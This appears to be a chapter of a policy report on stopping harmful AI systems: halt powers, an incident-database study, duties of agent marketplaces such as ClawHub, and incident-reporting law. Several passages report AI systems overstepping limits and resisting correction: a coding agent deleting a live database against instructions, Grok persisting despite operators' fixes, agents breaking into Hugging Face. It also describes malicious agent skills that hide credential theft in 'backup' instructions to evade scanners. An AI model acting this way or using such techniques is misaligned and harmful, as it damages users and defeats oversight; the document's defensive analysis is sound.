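Aviation law treats grounding an aircraft and returning it to service as one procedure. After Boeing 737 MAX crashes at Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines, China grounded the model on 11 March 2019, European regulators on 12 March and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 13 March. The FAA acted on preliminary evidence, before anyone had established the cause. Its order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing.

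The design fault lay in how an automated flight-control system interacted with a sensor and the pilots, so replacing a part would not have been enough. The return to service required new software, new pilot training, regulatory review and recertification. The grounding order had set no date for the return, which depended on proof that the risk was gone. Airlines did not have to wait for the accident investigations to finish. The FAA lifted the ban in November 2020, after 20 months, and each aircraft had to undergo the specified corrections before it flew again.

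The same approach could work for the 5,000 customers with duplicate payments. A regulator would halt payments at once, without waiting for the provider to find the bug. The provider would then correct the software, and an independent tester would test it on payment batches that are interrupted and restarted. Each customer's agent would regain access to the payment service only after installing the correction, perhaps with a low spending limit for the first week.

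However, agents are harder to recertify than aircraft because a change to the model can make a successful test out of date. Perez also observes that airlines can use their own engineers and flight data to challenge a manufacturer, while firms that deploy AI cannot inspect the model and regulators are only beginning to learn how to test it. Returning an agent to service would therefore require monitoring afterwards and a new test when the model changes.

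A full halt is not always necessary. When the US road safety regulator recalled two million Teslas in 2023 over their Autosteer feature, the company sent a software update that added warnings and restrictions, and every car stayed on the road. Similarly, a faulty payment agent could lose its power to make payments but continue to sort invoices and prepare payments for a person to approve.

### When a halt is wrong or goes too far

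Stopping a service can itself do serious damage. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster of 2010, the US government imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. A federal court blocked it, partly because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had exploded. The government then replaced the order with another to the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, permits for deepwater drilling fell by about 71%, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, though other causes may have contributed. The court's objection applies directly to AI, because a fault in one agent does not show that every agent built on the same model has it.

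TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the concern that halts under the federal bill could be costly for businesses that have built their operations around a few models. If a halt costs customers €2 million a day and the suspected fault could cause €100 million of damage, the halt is worthwhile on any day when the chance of that damage is above 2%. If a week of investigation reduces the chance to 0.5%, continuing the halt does more harm than good, even though it was right to start it. Officials will rarely have such precise figures, especially for catastrophic risks, but the example shows why they should have to justify a halt again as the evidence changes.

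People also abuse stop powers. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delays. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely. An attacker who can forge a halt order could take thousands of firms' agents out of service at once. The more people who may issue such an order, the more identities there are to steal, so Perez recommends checking the sender's authority over the service as well as their identity.

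His other safeguards apply to the order itself. It should identify the activity to be stopped, limit disruption to other users and give reasons. It should expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that it is necessary, and it should state the conditions for resuming service and who may certify that the firm has met them. Affected parties should get prompt review. These demands are reasonable even in an emergency, because an official who has time to decide on a halt can usually write down what should stop and why. The detailed conditions for resuming service may have to follow a few days later, once someone understands the fault.

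Perez would also require authorities to evaluate a system and give a reasoned decision within a fixed period when a deployer presents credible evidence of danger. For the bank, this may be more useful than a power to stop the agent itself. It could submit its payment data and get an answer, and the provider would have a chance to show that the duplicates had an innocent explanation.

Existing AI laws leave open who pays for a mistaken halt. A provider that had to compensate customers for every false alarm would tend to wait too long before halting, while one that never had to pay could cut off a competitor's agent and call this a safety measure. A reasonable compromise would protect firms that halt in good faith on documented evidence, and make them liable if they had no such evidence or kept the halt in place after the evidence no longer supported it.

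Some halts will be necessary even though they hurt people who did nothing wrong. Perez therefore proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities have a duty to maintain a minimum service without the halted AI, enough to assess urgent patients, authorise payments or keep water running. They would have to pay for staff, training and paper procedures that may go unused for years. But officials would be less reluctant to halt a dangerous system if doing so didn't shut down a hospital.

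## How often AI systems have been stopped

As far as public records show, most AI systems that cause harm keep running. The most detailed evidence comes from a preprint on halting by Perez, who reviewed 1,400 reported incidents to see what, if anything, stopped the system. He also searched forty laws, standards and company policies for rules on halting.

### How Perez studied the incidents

The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms that a non-profit maintains. Its May 2026 edition had 1,480 entries on events going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop his coding rules and applied the rules to the other 1,400.

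Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first round of coding. Each received the database's summary of an incident and up to eight reports about it, but not the other's answers. It then recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system and, if nothing had, whether anything could have. Where the models disagreed, Perez decided the case himself or applied fixed rules, including a last-resort rule that went against his own argument. He registered the procedure publicly before using it on the whole set, but after looking at the disagreements in 200 incidents. He then dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, leaving 1,213.

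In this study, Perez does not count an apology, a later repair, a lawsuit or the withdrawal of a system after the harm is over as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and then continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez records that nothing stopped the robot. It's not clear that he applies this rule consistently, because he does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, which came after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian.

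### What stopped the systems

In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%, there was no stop. The other 241 divide as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Example or meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision | 76 | Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016, after it began producing racist posts |
| A government agency | 58 | California suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021 |
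| A court | 41 | A Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022 |
| An infrastructure provider | 34 | A platform or cloud host cuts the system off |
| Built-in technical means | 32 | A cutoff inside the system acts in real time |

The built-in cutoff, which most people imagine when they hear "kill switch", was the least common of the five. People and institutions did most of the stopping, and they can be slow. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) examined 40 algorithms that organisations had abandoned because of actual or potential harm. The campaigns against them went through six stages: discovery of the harm, diagnosis, publicity, talks, a decision and the end of the system. That process is too slow to stop an agent that sends a duplicate payment every three seconds, though it may be good enough for a biased scoring program that an agency uses for years.

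The 80% figure comes from a database of reported incidents, so it is not the probability that a harmful AI system will keep running. A firm that halts an agent before it does damage has little reason to tell anyone. Conspicuous harms such as deepfakes are also more likely than a company's invoicing errors to be covered in the press and therefore added to the database.

Within those limits, the figure is fairly reliable. In 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. Of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically throughout, 82.6% involved no stop.

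Two models can agree and still be wrong. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen mainly because they were difficult or important, and corrected five. He is the study's only author, and it does not appear to have been peer reviewed.

### What was missing when nothing stopped them

Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible in principle. Of the 972 incidents in which no stop occurred, 340 had a stop available that nobody used. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but not available. The missing element was legal in 506 of these cases and technical in 126.

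A legal gap here means that the system could have been stopped in practice, but nobody had the authority to stop it or to make someone else stop it. Perez's main example is COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Researchers and litigants documented its errors and racial skew, but the courts that heard the challenges did not halt its use, and no other institution had the job of reviewing or withdrawing it. His example of a technical gap is a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer, killing the car's driver. The car's cameras did not distinguish the trailer from the bright sky, and technology that could have recognised the danger in time did not yet exist.

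These classifications are much less reliable than the overall count of stops. The models' classifications of whether a stop had been feasible matched in only 60% of incidents, with a kappa of 0.32. One reason is that a firm can nearly always switch off its own system. If no law obliges it to, the incident could be classified either as one where a stop was available but unused or as one where the legal authority was missing. The models' classifications differed on this point in 273 of the 972 cases.

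The large share of legal gaps also depends on one convention. Perez's rules treat harm from deepfakes and similar content on platforms as a legal gap, because he thinks the main things missing are a duty to remove it and a remedy that works across borders. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is that platforms cannot reliably detect such content beforehand would call many of these gaps technical. Perez tested the effect by reclassifying the 78 cases in which this rule had settled a disagreement between the models. The legal share then fell from 80% to 77% or 68%, depending on which category he moved them to.

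That test is too mild, because the models also applied the convention themselves while coding. Both models cited it in 249 of the 506 cases coded as legal. The legal share would be about 41% if all 249 counted as technical, and about 67% if they were excluded. This study is therefore not enough to conclude that the obstacle to stopping AI is usually legal.

### Agentic systems

The result for agentic systems does not depend on deepfakes. Perez defines these systems much as others define agents, but he also includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots. The table sorts all 1,213 incidents by how independently the system acted. Its rows for stopped systems and unused stops are calculated from his percentages and totals.

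| | Non-agentic | Assists a human decision | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 155 | 48 | 38 |
| Stop available but unused | 190 | 103 | 47 |
| Stop absent: legal gap | 467 | 34 | 5 |
| Stop absent: technical gap | 71 | 25 | 30 |
| All incidents | 883 | 210 | 120 |

Where an agentic system had no stop, the technical means were missing in 30 cases and the legal authority in only five. A legislature can supply missing authority by naming someone who may order a halt, but a firm without the technical means cannot comply with that order. In those cases, the law has to require firms to build a mechanism for halting the system before they release it, and to keep that mechanism working.

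But only six of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents, while 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and one involved another kind of system. A car has to recognise a danger and brake almost at once, which may require technology that doesn't exist yet, whereas a payment service can refuse an agent's payments with ordinary technology. The study therefore provides little evidence about agents that buy paper or pay invoices.

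Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe a case from July 2025 in which an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database, although the user had asked it to pause changes to the code. The platform then hurried to separate development databases from live ones. This required no new technology, so a duty to build such safeguards in advance would have been easy to meet.

Nobody stopped 82 of the 120 agentic systems in the table, and Perez does not emphasise that a stop was available in 47 of those 82 cases. His rules put some doubtful cases in this group, so the true number may be lower. Still, a law that only required firms to fit a stop control would probably miss many of these incidents. Somebody must also have a duty to watch the agent and use the control.

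Agentic systems were nonetheless stopped most often, in 32% of incidents, compared with 23% for systems that assist a human decision and 18% for non-agentic ones. Perez does not know whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous. He also warns that the models were less reliable at judging autonomy than at identifying what had stopped a system, and he had not planned to compare legal and technical gaps by level of autonomy.

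The data include only two cases in which a system resisted being stopped. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the Grok chatbot kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. The data end before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the data are a poor guide to how the newest agents behave.

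### Other records of incidents

*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026), a peer-reviewed study of a different database, also found few systems that their owners had abandoned. The study searched the AIAAIC Repository, a crowdsourced collection of AI incidents and controversies. Of the repository's 2,109 entries in October 2025, 143 had a word such as "suspension" or "withdrawal" in the field for the organisation's response. On closer reading, only 91 of these described a system that its owner had abandoned, about 4% of all entries. In 85% of those 91 cases, the system was already in use.

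This is consistent with Perez's 20%, because a temporary halt can count as a stop in his study but not as abandonment in theirs. Many of the systems they excluded had resumed operating. Uber, for example, suspended its cars in Tempe but continued in Pittsburgh. A count of halts can therefore make the public look better protected than it is.

The 4% could also be too low, since it depends on what contributors entered in the response field. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), which used the same repository to classify how organisations make amends, found that the recorded responses varied significantly. The AI Incident Database has a similar weakness. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found 48 incidents in it with a formal public response from the party allegedly responsible. For many of the others, researchers have to work out from press reports whether anyone switched the system off.

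Chappidi and Singh found legal or regulatory concerns in 37 or 38 of the 91 abandonments (their paper gives both figures), and ethical concerns in 81. But in their small survey of people who work on AI, only one of the 17 projects that respondents had abandoned, or thought their organisation should have abandoned, involved legal concerns. Technical difficulties, internal politics and lack of money or staff were far more common, and many of the projects had not reached the public. Firms evidently stop some AI projects without publicity for their own reasons, and most of these decisions will not appear in incident databases.

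A simple count of stops also misses partial measures. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) classifies real responses to incidents, including disabling one feature, limiting a system to certain settings and pausing its release. Disabling only an agent's ability to make payments, for example, may be enough.

The number of reported incidents is growing quickly. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It recorded about 2,700 incidents and hazards from media reports in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in 2026 by the end of August. Some of this growth may reflect greater press interest, and the totals do not measure how many systems were halted.

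### What forty laws, standards and policies require

Perez's legal survey covered instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, along with technical standards and company policies. He looked for binding rules that let an authority order a halt, require a firm to carry one out, or require firms to build in the ability to halt. He did not count measures against a single user, such as suspending a fraudster's account, because the system keeps running for everyone else.

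Of the seven instruments with a binding halt rule, only the EU AI Act, Vietnam's AI law and Korea's older informatization law apply to a system that is already running. The other four are China's Measures on generative AI and on human-like services, Korea's AI Basic Act and California's AI Transparency Act. The category is broad. Under the Californian law, if a customer alters a licensed AI system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out. The customer must then stop using the system, but it keeps running for other licensees.

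All seven are in force, but the EU rules that cover running systems do not apply until December 2027. For now, only the Korean and Vietnamese laws have such rules that already apply, and Vietnam's transition period for older systems has not ended.

The figure of seven out of forty understates how often the law includes a binding halt rule. Eleven of the forty are voluntary documents, such as company policies and the OECD's AI principles, which could not contain a binding rule. Another thirteen are American state laws on companion chatbots, which Perez counts separately although they address much the same problem. Seven of the remaining sixteen have a binding halt rule. It is more worrying that so few rules apply to a running system.

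None of the chatbot laws requires the operator to end a conversation, even with a user in crisis. A California bill that did not become law would have required the chatbot to stop replying after a second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, until a human had reviewed the situation.

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022, one of the voluntary documents, calls for developers to describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, and how long the change would take to reach every copy. An agent provider should know this before an emergency, because a halt that takes a day to reach all customers may come too late for most of them.

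The survey leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes and employment law, but authorities used these laws for some of the best-known stops in the incident study. California stopped Pony.ai's driverless tests by suspending a permit, and an Italian court ruled in 2020 that Deliveroo had to change an algorithm for ranking its riders because it discriminated unlawfully. Authorities can therefore stop more AI systems than a count of AI laws suggests, especially in industries that already need permits. But few agents that buy paper or pay invoices need a permit, so authorities usually can't stop them by suspending one.

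## Duties of agent marketplaces and other distribution platforms

An agent that needs no permit still often reaches its users through a marketplace, app store or registry. The firm or project that runs such a distribution platform can refuse a dangerous agent before anyone installs it, but has much less control once users have their own copies.

Suppose the paper-buying firm gives its agent a new "skill" that compares stationers' prices but also sends the firm's passwords to a stranger. A skill is a folder of written instructions for the model, sometimes with scripts that the agent's program can run.

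### What a platform can do

The platform can start by checking the publisher's identity document or company registration. This makes it harder for a banned publisher to return under a new name and gives investigators a person or company to look for, but it doesn't prove that a skill is safe.

Next, the platform can read the skill's instructions and scripts and run them in a sealed environment with fake passwords. If a price-comparison skill opens the password file, the platform should reject it. The platform has to repeat the check for every update.

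The platform can also require publishers to declare which permissions a skill needs. The declaration protects users only if the program that runs the agent enforces it. According to *SoK* (2026), code in OpenClaw skills runs with the agent's full system permissions, so users would have to trust the publisher to keep to a label such as "web access only".

After release, the platform depends heavily on complaints from users and security researchers. A useful complaint form has fields for the skill's version, what the skill did and when. The platform can suspend the listing during an investigation and delist the skill if the complaint is right. The effect of delisting depends on where the skill or agent runs.

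| How it reaches the user | What happens after delisting | Who can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| It runs on the platform's own servers | The platform can end it for everyone at the same time | The platform |
| The user installed a copy | The copy keeps running | The user, or the agent provider if its program can block skills |
| The listing links to the publisher's server | Users who have already connected can keep using it | The publisher, its cloud host or the user |
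| Another registry has copied it | New users can still find it there | The other registry |

The agent's program can disable installed copies by regularly downloading a signed list of blocked skills and refusing to load anything on it. This usually requires the agent provider's cooperation. The list can identify a skill by its fingerprint, a short code calculated from its files, but changing a single character in those files changes the fingerprint, so the list should also be able to block a publisher. As with other halts, anything the skill has already started may continue.

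Phone makers have used remote removal for years. In March 2011 Google found malicious apps in its Android store. It delisted them, suspended the publishers' accounts, contacted law enforcement, deleted the apps from users' phones, emailed the people affected and sent an update to repair the damage. Remote removal can intrude on customers. In 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' Kindles because the seller had no right to the book, and later apologised. An agent platform should limit remote disabling to serious dangers and tell deployers at once, since a business may depend on the disabled skill.

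Even completely removing a skill does not secure the passwords it has already stolen, so warning users may do more good than the removal, provided the warning tells them which passwords and keys to replace. The platform should also keep the skill's files and the publisher's account records, and pass them to the agent provider and, where a crime is likely, to the police.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

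Researchers have studied these problems most closely on ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw. The security company Koi began auditing it in late January 2026 and disclosed a coordinated attack on 1 February. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February another security team had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts. One account had published 677 of them. The attackers imitated the names of popular skills and inflated their own download counts and ratings. Their skills stole browser passwords, keys to AI services and data from cryptocurrency wallets.

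Publishing a skill required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old, and nobody verified publishers' identities. A cap of ten skills per new account would have limited the attackers' twelve accounts to 120 skills, though the attackers could have opened more accounts.

Estimates of how many skills are malicious vary widely. Koi's first audit found 341 among 2,857 entries, or about 12%. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, examined 66,157 skills that were on ClawHub on 20 April and confirmed 627 as malicious, just under 1%. The registry was much larger by then, and the two teams used different methods, so the lower percentage does not prove that ClawHub had become safer. Counts of skills that are risky but not necessarily malicious are much higher. The security company Snyk found at least one security issue in 1,467 of 3,984 skills, but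 confirmed malicious payloads in only 76.

Zhao and colleagues ran a scanner on all 66,157 skills, and it flagged 2,473 as suspects. They ran each suspect in isolation with fake credentials, recorded which files it opened and what it sent over the network, and reviewed the evidence by hand. The reviewers confirmed about a quarter of the suspects as malicious. If ClawHub had automatically delisted everything the scanner flagged, it would have removed roughly three unconfirmed skills for every confirmed one. One person spending half an hour on each suspect would need about 31 working weeks to review them all.

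It is less clear how quickly malicious skills disappear. When Zhao and colleagues checked the registry again on 15 July, 86 days after their snapshot, they could still identify 23 of the 627 skills, 19 labelled malicious and four labelled suspicious. ClawHub no longer listed any of the 552 malicious skills from the two most prolific publishers. Most were eventually removed, but the study gives no removal times for individual skills. It also found the 627 more than two months after Koi's public warning, so some may have been available for a long time.

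Banning accounts is more efficient than removing skills one by one, since two publishers were responsible for 88% of the confirmed cases. But bans don't work for long if publishers can return. *Technical Report* (2026), which documents 76 malicious skills confirmed by hand, notes that attackers republish the same skill under new names and accounts. Some of these skills were still active when the report was published.

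OpenClaw first responded by having VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, scan published skills and rescan them daily. OpenClaw acknowledged that this was "not a silver bullet". One reason is that a skill can consist entirely of text. In the snapshot of 31 May described in *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), only about 10% of 67,453 skills included code files.

Even when a skill includes code, the danger may come from the combination of code and instructions. Zhao and colleagues analyse a skill for editing PowerPoint presentations whose instructions require the agent to "back up" every finished file. The backup script sends the file to an outside server. The instruction looks like a sensible precaution, and many legitimate scripts send files over the internet, so a reviewer has to read both parts to recognise the theft. Two rule-based scanners classified the skill as harmless.

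Scanners also give conflicting results. *After the Party* (2026) found that three security scanners disagreed on 38% of the skills they had all examined (23,702 of 61,990). *MalSkills* (2026) identified 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that claimed to run security checks, including ClawHub. Two authors had reviewed and reported these skills, but the platforms had not yet confirmed them.

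Scanning is still worthwhile, because it narrows 66,000 skills to a number people can review. A platform can reasonably hold a new skill for a day on a scanner's warning, but it needs better evidence to ban one permanently.

### China's duty for app stores

Article 25 of China's Measures on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, requires app distribution platforms to review apps before listing them, manage them afterwards and respond to emergencies, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). If an app offers a human-like service, the platform must check that the provider has completed the required safety assessment and filing. If the app breaks the rules, the platform must refuse to list it, attach a warning, suspend it or remove it.

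An app store can check easily and fairly objectively whether a filing exists. But it could do everything Article 25 requires without discovering that an app steals passwords. The article also doesn't mention copies that users have already installed. In City-Yuwa's translation, the penalty clause covers only the providers of human-like services, so authorities would need another law to fine a store that ignored its duty.

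A store that lists a purchasing agent has no duty under Article 25, because the Measures exclude work assistants. But if the agent is an app, the store must follow China's general rules on mobile apps, in force in their current form since August 2022. These require stores to verify developers' real identities and review what they list. A skill that users download from a website may fall outside both sets of rules.

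The May 2026 Implementation Opinions, which are guidance without legal force, give platforms a broader role. In Coinlive's English version, they list "distribution platform management" among ways to govern low-risk agents, alongside self-testing and industry self-regulation. They call for fair platform rules that clearly set out each side's responsibilities, and they propose a system for sharing security warnings along the supply chain. They also propose a registration platform where people could look up an agent's developer, how it runs and whether it has passed compliance checks. Such a register could help the paper-buying firm recognise a fake publisher, but the Opinions only tell the authorities to explore the idea.

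App stores' duties under the industry ministry's November notice are binding, but they cover only agents on phones, tablets and wearables.

### The closures at Doubao and Qwen

Doubao and Qwen could shut down their custom agents far more completely than an app store could, because the agents ran inside the companies' own services. Chen reports that both companies gave users advance notice. On Friday 3 July 2026, Doubao announced that its agent feature would go offline on 15 July because of "product function adjustments". The next morning, Qwen announced that its human-like and user-created agents would end on 10 July and its other agent functions on 15 July.

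As reported, neither notice gave the new Measures as the reason. The date and Qwen's reference to "humanlike" agents make a connection very likely, but this is an inference. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, present compliance as the motive in their headline. Liu Dingding, an industry observer they quote, is more cautious and lists several possible factors, including a wish to spend less on features with poor commercial prospects. Both motives may have played a part, since a company has little reason to pay for an expensive safety assessment of a feature that earns little.

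The shutdown also meant that Qwen's users would lose their agents' settings and past conversations. Doubao's users could view and export theirs until 15 October. Ma and Zhang write that Doubao would then permanently delete the data, whereas Chen reports that it would handle the data under its privacy policy and that users could no longer see or recover them in the app. The difference matters if someone later needs a conversation as evidence. The Measures require providers to announce the end of a service in advance where possible, but set no minimum notice period.

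### What EU law asks of platforms

The EU has two sets of rules that could apply to agent marketplaces, and neither fits them well.

The AI Act's duties for distributors have been enacted, but for the listed high-risk uses they do not apply until December 2027. A distributor is a firm in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, that makes an AI system available on the EU market. Before offering a high-risk system, it must check for the CE marking (the provider's declaration that a product meets EU rules), the declaration of conformity and the instructions. A distributor that has reason to think a system breaks the rules must not offer it. If it has already offered the system, it must bring the system into line, withdraw it or recall it, or make sure the provider does. If the system presents a risk, the distributor must also inform the provider or importer and the authorities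 at once.

A recall duty could in principle apply to agents already installed, which delisting does not affect. But it would cover an agent that ranks job applicants and not one that buys paper. It is also doubtful whether a marketplace that only hosts other firms' listings "makes available" the listed agents, and whether a skill is an AI system rather than a component of one.

The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, is broader. It requires hosting services, which store information for their customers, to let anyone report illegal content. The host must decide on reports promptly and carefully, and give the publisher reasons for any removal. If it knows about illegal content and fails to act quickly, it can lose its protection from liability. The European Commission already treats Apple's App Store and Google Play as online platforms under this law, so an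 agent listing in either store should fall under its rules. A registry where strangers upload skills works in much the same way.

It is less clear whether a dangerous agent counts as "illegal content". A skill that steals passwords breaks the law, and its listing helps spread it, but a badly designed agent that orders 400 boxes of paper by mistake may be legal even if many people complain about it. The act also prohibits authorities from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store, so a duty to scan every skill would be hard to derive from it.

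Larger platforms where consumers buy from traders must also collect and check traders' identity details. If they learn that a trader has sold something illegal, they must warn consumers who bought it in the previous six months. These duties would help someone who bought a malicious agent for personal use, but not the paper-buying firm, because a business is not a consumer and a free skill from an anonymous hobbyist may involve neither a trader nor a purchase.

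### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

In the United States, a Senate bill called the AI AGENT Act would require the largest platforms to let registered agents in, rather than require platforms to keep bad agents out. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, published a draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, it is pending before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

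The platforms covered here are mainly services on which agents act, such as online shops, rather than marketplaces that distribute agents. Goodman (2026) reports in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that the June draft covered platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers. A shopper on Amazon, for example, could choose an independent agent to buy things for her. Amazon would have to give such agents a separate interface on fair and non-discriminatory terms, with access equivalent to its own agent's.

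Agent providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before using these interfaces and certify that their agents meet duties similar to those of a trustee. An agent would have to follow the user's instructions and reasonable expectations, protect her data, keep real-time records that she could inspect, and avoid benefiting itself or its provider in ways that harm her. It could not use her data for advertising or pass its authority to another agent without her permission. These duties would also apply to a platform's own agent, so Amazon's Alexa could not steer her to a worse product to earn Amazon more money.

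The platform could still set security conditions and revoke a malicious agent's access. But it would have to report refusals to the FTC, and the agent provider could have them reviewed. The FTC could remove a provider from the register and treat violations as breaches of an FTC rule, which could lead to large fines. A provider certified by a recognised independent body would be presumed to have complied.

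Goodman doubts that the technology is ready. Nobody can yet reliably record why an agent made a particular choice, and an honest mistake about a user's taste may look the same as favouritism. If an agent buys the more expensive of two printers, it may have inferred that the user cares about quality, or its provider may be taking a commission. Goodman also worries that the FTC is less independent as keeper of the register because the president can dismiss its commissioners, a power the Supreme Court upheld in 2026.

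Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill also does not deal with agents that control the user's own browser and act as if they were the user. Such agents wouldn't use the special interface, so the platform might not recognise them and the register would not help.

### Policing agents without shutting out rivals

A duty to keep dangerous agents out also gives a platform a good excuse to keep competitors out. If a platform refuses another firm's agent for "security reasons", outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is protecting customers or its own sales. Scanners are not accurate enough to settle the question. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, one scanner's accuracy ranged from about 70% to 88%, depending on which language model it used.

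American telephone companies had a similar conflict with their customers. Goodman recalls the Carterfone decision of 1968, in which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required them to let customers connect other firms' devices to the network. AT&T then insisted on its own protective device between the network and that equipment. In the 1970s the FCC replaced this requirement with public technical standards and a register of approved devices. The network remained safe, and AT&T no longer decided which competitors could connect.

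The analogy only partly supports the register in Warner's bill because agents, unlike telephones, change after approval. The platform therefore needs some power to act after registration, before an agency can respond.

Europe's Digital Markets Act, which is in force, is meant to strike this balance for the largest platforms. It requires owners of designated operating systems to admit other firms' apps and app stores, but lets them protect the system's integrity with measures that are strictly necessary, proportionate and justified. Goodman notes that the EU has found the act's interoperability rules hard to enforce against Apple and Meta, so a similar American rule would probably lead to long disputes too.

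A platform should be able to suspend an agent at once if it has specific evidence of danger. It should then have to give the agent's provider that evidence within a day or two, and someone outside the business unit that sells the platform's competing product should decide any appeal. The platform should put its own agents through the same tests and publish failure rates for both its own agents and those of other providers. A wrongly suspended provider would lose a few days of sales, which can hurt a small firm, but leaving a password-stealing agent online during the appeal would usually do more damage.

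### Registries without a paid operator

These procedures require staff, but many open-source registries depend on volunteers or a small project team and get little help from users. *After the Party* found that nearly 78% of ClawHub's skills had neither a star nor a comment, and that 85% of the readable skills showed signs of privileged access. Activity in OpenClaw's core code had also fallen from its spring peak, so the registry may have to maintain a huge number of skills with less attention from contributors.

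The law is uncertain here too. The Digital Services Act covers services normally provided for payment, which may exclude a registry run entirely by volunteers. If the act does apply, even a very small host must accept reports of illegal content, though it is exempt from most of the duties of larger platforms. Under the preamble to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from December 2027, merely hosting software in an open repository does not make the host a distributor.

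If every volunteer registry had to review all its skills, some would probably close and their contents would move elsewhere. Copies are already common. Zhao and colleagues cite a public archive of ClawHub skills on the code-hosting site GitHub, and a separate site, SkillsMP, that reports collecting more than 2.27 million skill files. A skill that ClawHub removes may survive in such collections, possibly without its warning label.

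Even a volunteer registry can cheaply limit how much a new account publishes, provide an address for security reports, keep copies of removed skills for investigators and publish a machine-readable list of blocked skills. The more expensive work should fall to firms that earn money from agents using the registry. An agent provider that lets its customers install skills from ClawHub with one click can check the blocked list every hour, disable dangerous copies and pay for human review of the skills its customers use most.

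## Reporting incidents and systemic risks

A registry that removes a dangerous skill protects its own visitors, but other registries, agent providers and deployers also need to hear about it. Likewise, if the payment agent's provider quietly corrects the fault, 5,000 customers have to discover the duplicate payments themselves, and a competitor whose software has the same fault is not warned. Few firms report such problems voluntarily, because doing so can lose them customers and lead to lawsuits. Lawmakers have begun to require reports, though mostly from the developers of the most powerful models.

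### Events and risks

An incident report describes something that has happened, such as 40 duplicate payments, while a risk report describes something that could happen. For example, the provider's engineers might find in a test, before any customer has lost money, that the software repeats payments after a pause. A near miss falls between the two. If the bookkeeper catches the batch just before the first payment, nobody loses anything, but the provider learns as much about the fault as it would from an expensive accident.

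It is uncertain whether EU law requires firms to report near misses. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the law should require a report when a near miss shows that a model has become materially more dangerous.

A law can set a deadline for reporting an incident that runs from its discovery, because an incident happens on a particular date. Regular reports suit risks better, since a risk usually grows gradually and people will disagree about when it became serious enough to report. California's SB 53 already requires the largest developers to summarize for the state how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. New York will require such summaries every three months from January 2027, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

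The Californian summaries cover only the assessments a developer chooses to make, so a developer can reveal less by investigating less. The Institute for Law & AI instead recommends quarterly reports on every category of catastrophic risk, with an update within 24 hours if a risk rises substantially above the last reported level.

### Detection and thresholds

Nearly every reporting deadline runs from when the firm discovers the incident, so a firm with poor monitoring has more time to report. New York's 72-hour deadline starts running when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe one has. The second condition prevents a firm from gaining time by never formally deciding what happened. A firm can still delay the deadline by not looking for incidents, so the Institute for Law & AI wants California to require reasonable detection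 procedures as well.

The EU's reporting rule for high-risk systems also depends on causation. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the provider must have established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. With an agent, this may take some time. A duplicate payment, for example, could have been caused by the model, the agent's program, the bank or an employee.

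The firm then has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report. Most of the rules below set a high threshold.

| Rule and status | Trigger | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
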